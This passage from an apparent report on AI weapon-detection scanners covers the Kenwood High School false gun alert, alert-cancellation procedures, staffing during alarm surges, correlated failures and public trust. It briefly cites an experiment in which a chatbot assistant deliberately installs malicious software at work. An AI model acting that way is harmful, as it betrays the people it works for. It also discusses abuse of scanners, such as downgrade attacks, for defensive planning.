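If its contract lets it export scans, an operator can get part of the benefit of variety without buying a second set of scanners. It can save a sample of scans, run them overnight through another developer's software, trained on different images, and have an officer review the ones that only the second program flags. This doesn't lengthen queues. If each program misses 10 percent of threats and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second program would flag 45 percent of the threats that the first one missed. The sample also needs test threats, including the deceptions found in earlier tests. If only the second program flags a threat, every site that uses the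 first program probably has the same gap.

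## Responding when alarms are false, at one site or at many

When a scanner raises a false alarm, staff have minutes to decide how to respond, and a bad decision can do more harm than the scanner's mistake. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, safety officials dismissed a false alarm in about two minutes, but armed police still came.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools has used Omnilert's gun-detection cameras since 2023, and its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Trained safety staff review each image the software flags and either validate or cancel the alert. They notify the county police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only for their information.

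On Monday 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of Doritos. The times below come from the school district's update, except for the 7:21 dispatch, which comes from the lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

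| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers (lawsuit) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

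Omnilert's own reviewers had checked the image and passed it on to the district. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesman said the image "closely resembled a gun being held", blaming the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen said the picture police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

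According to the lawsuit, the alert carried a 90 percent confidence rating. Anyone who read that as a 90 percent chance of a gun would have been badly misled. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the district's alerts had required a call to the police. That figure doesn't give the accuracy of a 90 percent rating, because it covers alerts at every score and some of the rest may have shown toy guns or an officer's holstered pistol. It does show that an alert nobody had checked was weak evidence of a threat.

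The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the student's hand. The inspector general noted that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who told her that officers had cleared the grounds.

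People left out the doubt as they passed the alert on. The software had flagged something that might be a gun. The principal's text to the school resource officer reportedly called it "maybe not" a gun, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, an unsigned post on a compliance blog. By the time officers set out, they were looking for a person with a weapon.

Allen told reporters that police pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. Body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching the students, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Other details come only from the lawsuit, which alleges that at least six police cars came, that the principal had sent the resource officer a screenshot, and that the responding officers had the picture but didn't study it before drawing their guns. EssentiallySports' *Did an AI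 Weapons Detection System at a Baltimore County High School* (2026), relaying an NBC News report, lists the lawsuit's claims as unreasonable search and seizure, false imprisonment and negligence. No court has ruled on them.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the system because, according to the Banner, the software focuses on moving objects and not on race or gender. But a detector that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes on dark skin or in poor light. Settling the question would require comparing false alarm rates for different groups of students on the same cameras. Allen's family, who are Black, still believe that bias played a part.

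### Why the cancellation didn't hold

The superintendent had said that someone must verify a credible threat before police respond, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. At Kenwood the verification worked, but the principal could start a police response without it. The district's spokesperson first told the Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, and later said that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. If the district needed days to state its rule correctly, the principal could hardly have been sure of it on the evening of the alarm.

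Training is unlikely to have helped much. Investigators heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but the district had no attendance logs to confirm it. Bureau of AI reports that the principal was apparently never trained.

The police didn't act as a check either. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and Omnilert says all of them also got the cancellation. The students' lawyer asks why none of those ten warned the officers on their way to the school, and the public accounts don't explain why. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

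This roundabout response would also have been useless against a real gun. The police arrived 19 minutes after the alert and 17 minutes after the reviewers had finished. If the reviewers had seen a gun, they would have called the police at about 7:06.

### One person cancels, and the cancellation follows the alert

The Kenwood case suggests that one person on duty, with a named deputy, should decide whether an alert stands, and that anyone else worried by the image should call that person. This must not stop people from reporting what they see for themselves, since a reviewer can cancel a real alert by mistake. A teacher who sees a gun in a corridor should call the police at once, because the sighting is new evidence. The principal at Kenwood had only the image that the reviewers had already judged.

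A cancellation also has to reach everyone the alert reached, including people who got it second-hand. Omnilert told TMZ that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). Its notice went to the original recipients, but a screenshot of an alert doesn't update when the alert is cancelled. Staff should therefore forward a link to a page that shows the alert's current status. If an alert reaches the police dispatcher any other way, the dispatcher should check that page or phone the reviewer, which would take less than a minute, before sending armed officers.

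Each additional recipient raises the chance that someone acts on a canceled alert. If each recipient independently had a 95 percent chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that at least one missed it would be 14 percent with three recipients and 54 percent with 15 (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same information, and train executive staff and police twice a year.

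The district said that it would adopt the recommendations and that it had retrained administrators and police partners in November 2025. That month, police searched Parkville High School, in the same district, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon (Hoodline, 2025). Hoodline doesn't say whether reviewers had validated the alert, so it isn't clear whether the retraining had failed or a reviewer had made an honest mistake. A drill would test the procedure better than checking a training log. Bureau of AI suggests one in which the reviewer cancels an alert and a second person then acts on the original.

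### When the reviewer believes the picture

Human review didn't stop a false alarm at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, in December 2025. A student carried a clarinet like a shouldered rifle, and ZeroEyes' software flagged the image. The company's reviewers passed the alert on, the school went into lockdown, and police arrived and found the clarinet. News reports said the student was wearing camouflage for a themed dress-up day. A co-founder of ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that the company didn't regard the alert as an error and that it was better to send police than not to.

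He has a point, because someone who sees what looks like an aimed rifle has little time to investigate. But the reviewers had the same picture as the software, so anything misleading in it could mislead both. They lacked other information, such as a second camera angle or a phone call to someone in the building who knew about the costumes.

Police can start driving while somebody makes that call. The response can then grow as the evidence does:

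| What staff know | What they do | What they tell the police |
|---|---|---|
| The software has flagged an image | The reviewer looks at it, and nobody else acts | Nothing |
| The reviewer can't rule out a gun | The reviewer checks live video and phones someone on site, and staff lock nearby doors | "Unconfirmed", with the image, and a request to wait nearby |
| The reviewer sees a gun on live video, or a person on site sees one | The school locks down | "Confirmed", with the place and a description |
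| Someone hears shots or finds an injured person | The school locks down and gives aid where it is safe | Everything known, as it arrives |

The second row needs a time limit, perhaps a minute, after which the reviewer must either cancel the alert or treat the threat as confirmed. Officers on their way must be told that the threat is unconfirmed, and told of any later cancellation. If a school sends the full response to every flagged image, anyone can deliberately summon armed police by holding an object in the right pose. Hoax emergency calls, known as swatting, have had the same effect for years.

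### When alarms outrun the staff

Staff can resolve a single false alarm by following a sound procedure, but a surge also requires enough officers on shift to do the searches. Suppose a checkpoint screens 2,000 bags an hour and each search takes three minutes, so one officer can search 20 bags an hour. At a 5 percent alarm rate, 100 bags an hour need a search, which occupies 5 officers. At 30 percent, 600 bags do, which occupies 30.

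Officers can reduce that number by looking at the image first. The last column assumes that viewing takes 8 seconds and clears 80 percent of the flagged bags without a search (both figures are invented).

| Alarm rate | Alarms an hour | Officers, if they search every flagged bag | Officers, if they view the image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 300 | 15 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 600 | 30 | 7.3 |

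Clearing flagged bags by looking only at the image lets some weapons through, because an officer who misses a fifth of the weapons on screen will also clear a fifth of the flagged weapons. Schools with walk-through gates may not be able to clear alarms this way.

These numbers are also minimums, because they are enough only if no officer is ever idle. Alarms arrive irregularly, so if a checkpoint had exactly 5 officers for 5 officers' work, its queue would keep growing. If bags arrive at random and search times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 1.8 minutes with 6 officers and about half a minute with 7.

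If the alarm rate jumps to 30 percent while only 5 officers are searching, the backlog grows by 500 bags an hour. Without more officers, the site can keep pace only by cutting the flow to 333 bags an hour, a sixth of normal. One airport could borrow the 25 extra officers it needs from others in the region. If a bad update hits ten airports, they need 250 extra officers and have nobody to borrow from.

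Camera systems need fewer people but could run short of staff just as quickly. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County gets 12 false positives a day, a figure the district hasn't confirmed. Reviewing them would take 24 minutes at two minutes each. If a faulty update multiplied the alerts by 50, reviewers would face 600 a day, or one a minute over ten hours. That would occupy two people full time, or six if three people looked at each alert, as at Kenwood.

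The operator has to decide in advance what happens to alerts that nobody has reviewed. If they go to the police automatically, a software fault could send armed officers to dozens of schools. If they expire, an attacker could hide a real alert among many false ones. A sensible compromise is to bring in reviewers from outside the district, have them check the images most likely to show a gun first, and tell schools that they can no longer rely on the cameras.

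### Finding out whether other sites have the same problem

A problem shared by many sites can be too small to notice at any one of them but clear when their alarm counts are added together. A checkpoint that scans 2,000 bags an hour with a 5 percent alarm rate averages 100 alarms an hour, with a standard deviation of about 10. A rise to 115 at one checkpoint is no reason to worry, because chance alone produces a count that high in about 7 percent of hours. If ten such checkpoints all rise to 115 in the same hour, the total is 1,150 against an expected 1,000. The standard deviation of the total is only about 31, so chance would almost never produce that increase.

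Real counts vary more than this because holiday luggage differs from business luggage, so each site should compare its counts with its own records for similar hours. Someone still needs to see every site's counts at once. The vendor usually can, but it may be slow to announce that its own product is at fault, so a district or national agency should collect the counts itself.

Staff can then narrow down the cause by checking what the affected sites have in common. If alarms have risen only where the new software version is running, the update is probably the cause. If they have risen at every site, including those with another maker's scanners, people are probably carrying something new. If they have risen at one door during one hour each day, staff should find out who comes through it then.

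### Five ways to relieve the pressure

Every way of relieving the pressure has a cost, and most could give something to a person who caused the alarms on purpose.

| Choice | What it costs | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the lanes | Missed flights or lessons | A dense crowd that nobody has screened |
| Return to older procedures | More staff, and older equipment in working order | A check whose weak points people have had years to learn |
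| Raise the alarm threshold | More misses | A weapon that needs less disguise |
| Undo an update | Whatever the update had improved | A weakness that the update had fixed |
| Close | The whole service | The disruption itself, if that was the aim |

If only the updated sites have a problem, undoing the update is usually the best choice, because testers already know how the old version performs. The operator needs a saved copy, the right to reinstall it, and an approval that still covers it. The operator should also check why the vendor released the update. If it fixed a weakness that let people deceive the scanner, someone who knew of the weakness could cause false alarms to get the old version back. Computer security specialists call this a downgrade attack.

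Raising the threshold is quicker, but its effect on detection depends on what went wrong. In the bell-curve model used for setting thresholds, a scanner with a 5 percent false alarm rate detects 95 percent of weapons. Suppose an update raises every score, for weapons and harmless items alike, until the false alarm rate is 30 percent. Raising the threshold by the same amount restores both rates. If the update raised only the scores of harmless items, the same correction returns false alarms to 5 percent but cuts detection to roughly 70 percent. The alarm counts are the same in both cases, and only sending test weapons through at the new setting can distinguish them.

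Older procedures are a good fallback if a site has kept them usable. Four to five officers can view all 2,000 images at 8 seconds each, compared with the 30 needed to search every flagged bag at the higher rate. But an airport that cut staff after moving to image on alarm only may not have enough officers on shift, and those it has may be out of practice. European airports were able to return to the 100 ml limit on liquids in 2024 because travellers and staff still remembered it.

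Slowing the lanes keeps every check in place, so it suits a surge that should pass within an hour. If the surge lasts longer, the crowd becomes the greater danger, and staff can spread people out, open more entrances with hand searches, or let people wait in another part of the building.

Closing or evacuating a site calls for caution because it moves people to a place an attacker can predict. In March 1998, at a middle school near Jonesboro, Arkansas, a boy set off the fire alarm, and he and a friend then shot at the students and teachers who came outside, killing five people. An attacker could exploit a scanner alarm in the same way. Unless staff have confirmed a threat inside, keeping people where they are, behind locked doors, is often safer than evacuating.

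Whichever choice a site makes, it should keep random searches and test weapons going during the surge. Managers under pressure are likely to drop them because they seem to add to the work, but someone causing the alarms can't control these checks. An operator that changes settings at many sites should start with a few, as it would with an update, because a bad change could cause problems at all of them.

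### Waves of false alarms on record

The best-documented waves of false alarms show how long a correction takes and what hoaxers can achieve with little effort, though they didn't come from AI scanners. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. He later said he had mistaken the drill for a real attack. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the alert system, investigated and found that state officials had confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile.

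At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones but did not notify people who had already received it that it was false. Staff had no correction ready, and one reached phones only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Kenwood's cancellation promptly reached the people who had received its alert, but not the people they had passed it to. The Hawaii agency afterwards required a second person to approve alerts and prepared a correction in advance. A school or airport can write its "false alarm" message now, including the one for parents, and check that it goes out through the same channels as the alarm.

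India's government told parliament that airlines and airports received 999 hoax bomb threats in 2024 up to mid-November, nearly ten times as many as in all of 2023. More than 500 came in the last two weeks of October, many through anonymous social media accounts. After threats, an Air India flight from Delhi to Chicago landed in Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, and Singapore sent fighter jets to escort another aircraft. A hoax that took a few minutes to send could lose an airline a day's flying.

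The authorities couldn't keep giving every message the full response. Press reports in late October said that India's aviation security regulator had told the committees that assess threats to consider who had sent a message, whether the account was anonymous, and whether it had threatened many flights. This is another scaled response, and it has the same weakness, because someone planning a real attack could imitate a hoax. Scanner operators are in a better position than those committees because an officer can open the bag, while the committees had only the message to judge.

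Public sources record no case in which a shared fault or a deliberate attack made AI weapon scanners raise false alarms at many sites at once. Baltimore City's gates normally produce thousands of alarms each morning. The European restriction of 2024 concerned what scanners might miss, rather than false alarms. Kenwood and Parkville used the same software, but their alarms came weeks apart and nothing suggests a common trigger.

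A small wave of false alarms could easily have gone unreported, though. Baltimore County's schools had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general examined them only after police drew guns on a student and people complained. If an update had doubled the alerts across several districts for a morning and reviewers had cancelled them all, the only trace would be in the vendor's logs, which nobody outside the company routinely sees.

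## Judging what failures do to public trust

A wave of false alarms can't change public opinion if nobody hears about it. People learn about a scanner's errors from the news or at their own school, and those errors may make them doubt the device, the institution that runs it, or AI in general. A parent might decide that a school's gates are useless and still trust the principal. After Kenwood, a parent could reasonably see the cameras' error as an ordinary mistake but lose confidence in the district, because armed police came after its reviewers had cancelled the alert.

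An operator should want the public's trust in a scanner to match its performance. If the scanner turns out to be worse than people believed, they ought to trust it less, and a campaign to win back their trust without fixing the scanner would do harm.

### How much trust a failure should cost

Suppose a parent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the school's gates are good, missing 5 percent of knives, and a 20 percent chance that they are poor, missing 30 percent. (All of these figures are invented.) The parent therefore expects the gates to miss 10 percent of knives. Then a student gets a knife through. By Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how readily it would produce the event,

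P(poor | one miss) = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.60

The parent should now expect a miss rate of 20 percent, twice the earlier figure, so a sharp loss of trust after one failure can be reasonable.

If the parent also learns that testers sent 20 knives through the gates and that this was the only miss, the chance that the gates are poor falls below 1 percent, and the expected miss rate is about 5 percent. The same miss should then leave the parent more confident than before. News reports usually describe the miss and leave out the 19 knives that the gates caught, because no one has published those results.

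False alarms affect trust differently. If a school has told parents to expect alarms on 5 percent of students, they learn nothing new about the gates from one more alarm on a water bottle, though they may learn a good deal about the school from how staff treat the student.

How much one scanner's failure should lower trust in other systems depends on what they share. A missed weapon at one school is strong evidence about the reliability of scanners at another school running the same software at the same threshold, weaker evidence about a competitor's product, and almost no evidence about software that reads mammograms.

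### Do people blame other systems too?

The most direct evidence comes from government services. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people for *Algorithmic Transference*, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants typically read a short account of a mistake in a public service, such as a cut to a disabled woman's care hours. The accounts differed only in whether an algorithm or a person had made the mistake. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to get the same job wrong somewhere else.

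| What had failed | Participants | Rating after an algorithm failed | Rating after a person failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments, US representative sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, technology workers | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate stated | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
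| Police monitoring of child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a d of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The difference is modest, but it appeared in all of these samples, including the technology workers.

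Longoni and colleagues think it happens because people see algorithms as similar to one another. Participants rated the algorithms as more alike (5.60 on a 7-point scale) than the people doing the same job (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers told participants that the states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap between algorithm and human almost vanished (4.64 against 4.45). The gap also vanished when a person would make the final decision at the second site.

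Scanner operators can use the first of these remedies, saying that their system is different, only if it is true. Two airports with different brands of scanner may be running the same detection algorithm. The second remedy, assuring the public that a person always decides, has a similar limit. Under image on alarm only, an officer makes the final decision about flagged bags and never sees the others, so the assurance is false for every threat the algorithm misses.

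The police experiment is closest to weapon screening. Besides expecting more failures, participants said they would trust a second police department much less if it used an algorithm (a rating of 2.52) than if it used a person (4.02; d = 1.13). But the expectation of failure accounted for only 0.36 of that 1.5-point gap. Much of the rest may be a dislike of police using algorithms to watch families at all, whether or not the algorithms fail.

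None of these experiments had a comparison group that didn't read about a failure, so they can't show how much the failure itself reduced trust. They show that reading about an algorithm's failure leads to more pessimistic expectations than reading about a human's. Several of the stories described a system that got most of its decisions wrong, which is far worse than a gate that stops students for their laptops. Participants answered immediately, about imaginary services, so the experiments don't show how long the effect would last.

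### Later tests of spreading distrust

Related experiments by other teams have had less consistent results. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software at work. Readers thought worse of the whole group of assistants, and this effect was no greater for chatbots than for humans. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and readers judged AIs or humans in general. They thought worse of AIs in general, but not of humans in general.

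Manoli and colleagues call the second result a double standard, but everyone knows many humans, so they can learn very little about people in general from one bad assistant. The wrongdoing in the experiments was also deliberate, so the results are a better guide to how people react to an AI that seems malicious than to one that mistakes a clarinet for a rifle.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how beliefs about accuracy carry over when people use one AI system for several tasks. Their 240 participants used it to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, and its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. Participants who believed the system was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Within a task,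 people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

That would make the public equally slow to lose trust and to regain it. But it applies to one system doing different jobs. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes a survey experiment on whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, it found that people became less willing to use the others.

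Sometimes the blame falls on a person instead. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a technician who worked with AI support either succeeded or failed. Failure lowered all three measures of trust in the technician but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the AI, though this part of the study had 219 people and could have missed a small effect. Still, an officer who clears a bag that the software flagged may take most of the blame, and so might one who follows the software into a wrongful search.

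### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People who watch an algorithm work see its errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast how well business students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts next to the true answers, the results of human forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether a human's forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

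The model was better in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's on the student task and 90 to 97 percent more on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In the first study, they rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen neither perform. Seeing the human make larger mistakes didn't reliably lower confidence in the human. Of the people who saw both perform, 83 percent saw the model outperform the human, but the group as a whole was still less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform.

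Later work makes this look less like a general law. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports a preregistered study that set up the conditions most likely to produce aversion, but people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm. Adding a human to the process didn't make them rely on the advice more. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which varies with the subject and with what researchers call the AI. MIT Sloan reports that another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personal treatment.

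Searching bags requires little personal treatment, so trust in scanners should depend mainly on how capable they seem. Visible mistakes therefore affect trust, some more than they should. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study abstract reporting that people infer too much from AI failures on tasks humans find easy. Mistaking a bag of chips for a gun seems to be such a failure. It is fair evidence that the software makes mistakes a person would not, but it helps little in estimating how many real guns the software finds.

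### Does the public stop listening?

False alarms at a gate mostly affect the staff who have to answer them. The public has to respond when an alarm leads to a lockdown or an evacuation, and the best available comparison for that is research on weather warnings.

The strongest evidence of a cry-wolf effect comes from tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths, after controlling for other factors. Places with many false warnings may also differ in ways that the data don't capture, but casualties are a much better measure of how people respond to warnings than what they say they would do. Trainor, Nagele and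 colleagues (2015) also found that people took less protective action in counties with more false warnings, although people's own estimates of the false alarm ratio didn't predict what they did.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that residents of tornado country who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes contributed to the lower trust, which probably made people less willing to take shelter. If the same holds for schools, whether people follow a lockdown message depends partly on how much they trust the school.

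The contrary evidence is about as good. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, and neither the false alarm ratio in their county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they would take protective action. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents who faced evacuation orders for Hurricane Bertha, which largely spared South Carolina, and then for Hurricane Fran two months later. The false alarm for Bertha had little influence on most decisions to leave. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads using advice from a forecasting aid. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost improved both compliance with the advice and the quality of the decisions.

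About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false, so even a resident who is tired of them knows that about one in four is real. In the Baltimore City pilot, about one gate alarm in 1,750 led to a weapon. People's tolerance for false tornado warnings is therefore little guide to how they would respond to gate alarms that are almost always false. People can also check a tornado warning themselves, for example by looking at the sky or the radar, while a student behind a locked door has only the announcement.

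The tornado research therefore applies best to lockdowns that follow human review. Those are rare, and a real attack is so dangerous that most people would probably still comply after one or two false lockdowns. If lockdowns became weekly, the Simmons and Sutter result would be a serious warning. Students are more likely to respond to ordinary gate alarms by changing what they carry, as some did in Pinellas County.

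### Lawsuits, cancellations and new purchases

Public reaction to actual failures is easier to see in courts and budgets than in surveys. After the Utica stabbing, the victim sued the city, the school district, Evolv and a contractor, according to Undark, and the school went back to metal detectors. The Kenwood students also sued, and in both cases the claims concerned the institution as well as the technology.

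Most buyers have stayed with their vendors, including nearly all of the districts that could leave their Evolv contracts after the FTC case. Baltimore County kept its cameras after Kenwood. Nashville's schools kept working with Omnilert after its system missed the gun in the Antioch shooting, and the miss led the district to try Evolv gates at the school as well. By February 2026, the transit agency for the Las Vegas area had put ZeroEyes software in all of its transit centres. State legislators were meanwhile considering mandates.

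None of this shows that the public trusts the scanners. A district may keep a contract because it could not defend having dropped a security measure if an attack followed. Legislators who vote for a mandate may want to be seen acting after a shooting. Quay-de la Vallee, a computer scientist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Undark that what people expect of these technologies does not match what they can do. If so, continued buying could reflect too much trust.

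Utica's school stopped using its gates after an attack. The projects that stopped in Pinellas County and paused at Hempfield had no attack, but they had trouble with alarms on everyday belongings. These cases are too few to show which kind of error loses vendors more customers. It may well be false alarms, because thousands of people encounter one every morning, while a miss usually goes unnoticed.

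### What people say in surveys

Surveys find that many people are wary of AI. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found that 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 10 percent felt more excited than concerned. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites another Pew study, in which 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not.

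Airport screening has had better ratings, though the most useful figures are from 2012. In a Gallup poll that year, 54 percent of Americans said TSA was doing an excellent or good job of screening, and 41 percent thought its procedures were extremely or very effective at preventing terrorism on planes. The poll predates the failed covert tests of 2015 and the introduction of CT scanners at checkpoints, so it can't be taken as current opinion.

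The 2018 PDK poll, taken after the Parkland shooting, found that about three-quarters of parents supported metal detectors at every school entrance. The question was about metal detectors, not AI, and parents can support a measure without believing it works. No national survey appears to have measured how much the public trusts AI weapon detection, or how many weapons people think such systems miss. Without the second measure, nobody can tell whether trust is too high or too low.

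Public trust also depends on who runs the system. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,200 people about police uses of AI and found that respondents preferred use by a local sheriff to use by the FBI. The review *Trust in AI* (2024) finds that distrust of AI often carries over from distrust of whoever uses it. Distrust can therefore spread from the operator to the scanner as well as from the scanner to the operator. If a school has a bad reputation for discipline, people will probably distrust its new scanners from the first day, however well they work.

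### Would one large failure be worse than many small ones?

No published survey measures how a large correlated failure of weapon scanners affects trust, because no such failure has become public. The experiments above don't measure this either, since each described only one failing system. Something similar happened in Michigan, where the unemployment agency's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Longoni and colleagues used that case for one of their stories, but they compared an algorithm with a person, not a large failure with a small one.

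A shared failure would probably damage trust more than separate ones. When one school's gates fail, other districts can say that theirs are different, and this message removed the spillover in the experiments. It is no longer credible when a hundred schools' gates fail on the same morning. Such a failure would also get far more coverage than a hundred separate errors, and would leave no obvious alternative to switch to. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1984 that the harm an accident does to society depends heavily on what it signals about future risk, and a shared fault suggests that the remaining scanners may have it too.

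The opposing case starts from the same principle. Suppose ten schools run the same software and all miss the same kind of knife. In the parent's calculation, one miss multiplied the odds that the gates were poor by six. Anyone who treated the ten misses as independent would multiply those odds by about 60 million, although there was only one fault. A single fault can also have a single fix, which people may find easier to accept than errors they meet at the door every day. If people revise their beliefs only half as far as they should, one morning of simultaneous failures may change their trust less than a year of pointless searches.

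How much trust the public loses probably depends on the kind of failure. A crash or a flood of false alarms that a vendor fixes within hours gives people little reason to think weapons got through. They would have good reason to think so if a flaw shared by many scanners went unnoticed for two years and came to light after an attack, and the regulators who approved the scanners would deserve to lose some trust as well. Even if the public's opinion of the software recovers, people should be less confident that many scanners provide many independent defences.

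A district or airport could measure how a scanner failure affects public trust by asking a random sample of its users the same few questions every year, with separate questions about the scanner, the staff and AI generally. If a failure happens, it can check new answers against earlier ones and use districts with other scanners as a comparison group.

### Practices that can restore trust

Publishing false alarm rates does little harm to security, since anyone in the queue can count the alarms. Publishing detection rates is riskier, because a school that announces it misses 30 percent of small knives may encourage someone to bring one in. A sensible compromise is to publish results for broad classes of weapon, with the number of trials, and keep specific weaknesses private. The tornado and road-salting studies suggest that people cope well with uncertainty when they are told about it honestly.

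A more detailed explanation doesn't always build more trust. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, gave 103 students their grades in an online course and varied how much he explained about the calculation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless he explained the procedure. When he also showed them the raw scores and adjustments, the benefit disappeared. Similarly, a student stopped at a gate probably needs a sentence on what set off the alarm more than a page on the algorithm.

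No comparable experiment supports independent testing. It is valuable because it gives people a better reason for whatever trust they have than a vendor's own figures can. The tester should be free to publish a bad result and shouldn't depend on the vendor for further work.

A correction should come quickly and say what has changed. Jones and Silver (2020), in *This Is Not a Drill*, examined Twitter posts from Hawaii around the false missile alert of 2018 and found that expressed anxiety kept rising during the 38 minutes before the correction. The study didn't measure trust, but the delay is unlikely to have helped it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms that err partly because they assume the algorithms can't learn, and that evidence of learning reduces this avoidance. For a scanner, that evidence would be a retest showing that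 the new version no longer makes the mistake. Saying that the software "has learned" without a retest would win trust that the scanner may not deserve.

The most relevant field evidence is on redress for people wrongly stopped, and it is mixed. In Queensland, Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 60 police roadside breath-testing operations either to run as usual or to use a short script in which officers explained the stop, invited the driver's views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the encounter and of the police. Nearly all were innocent people whom police had stopped as a routine precaution, much like people at a checkpoint. But when MacQueen and Bradford (2015) ran a similar trial in Scotland, satisfaction and trust were lower with the new approach, so using a script may be worse than not using one if officers resent it or recite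 it badly.

Hospitals provide evidence on more serious harm. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's health system, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but the results at least contradict the fear that admitting fault brings more lawsuits.

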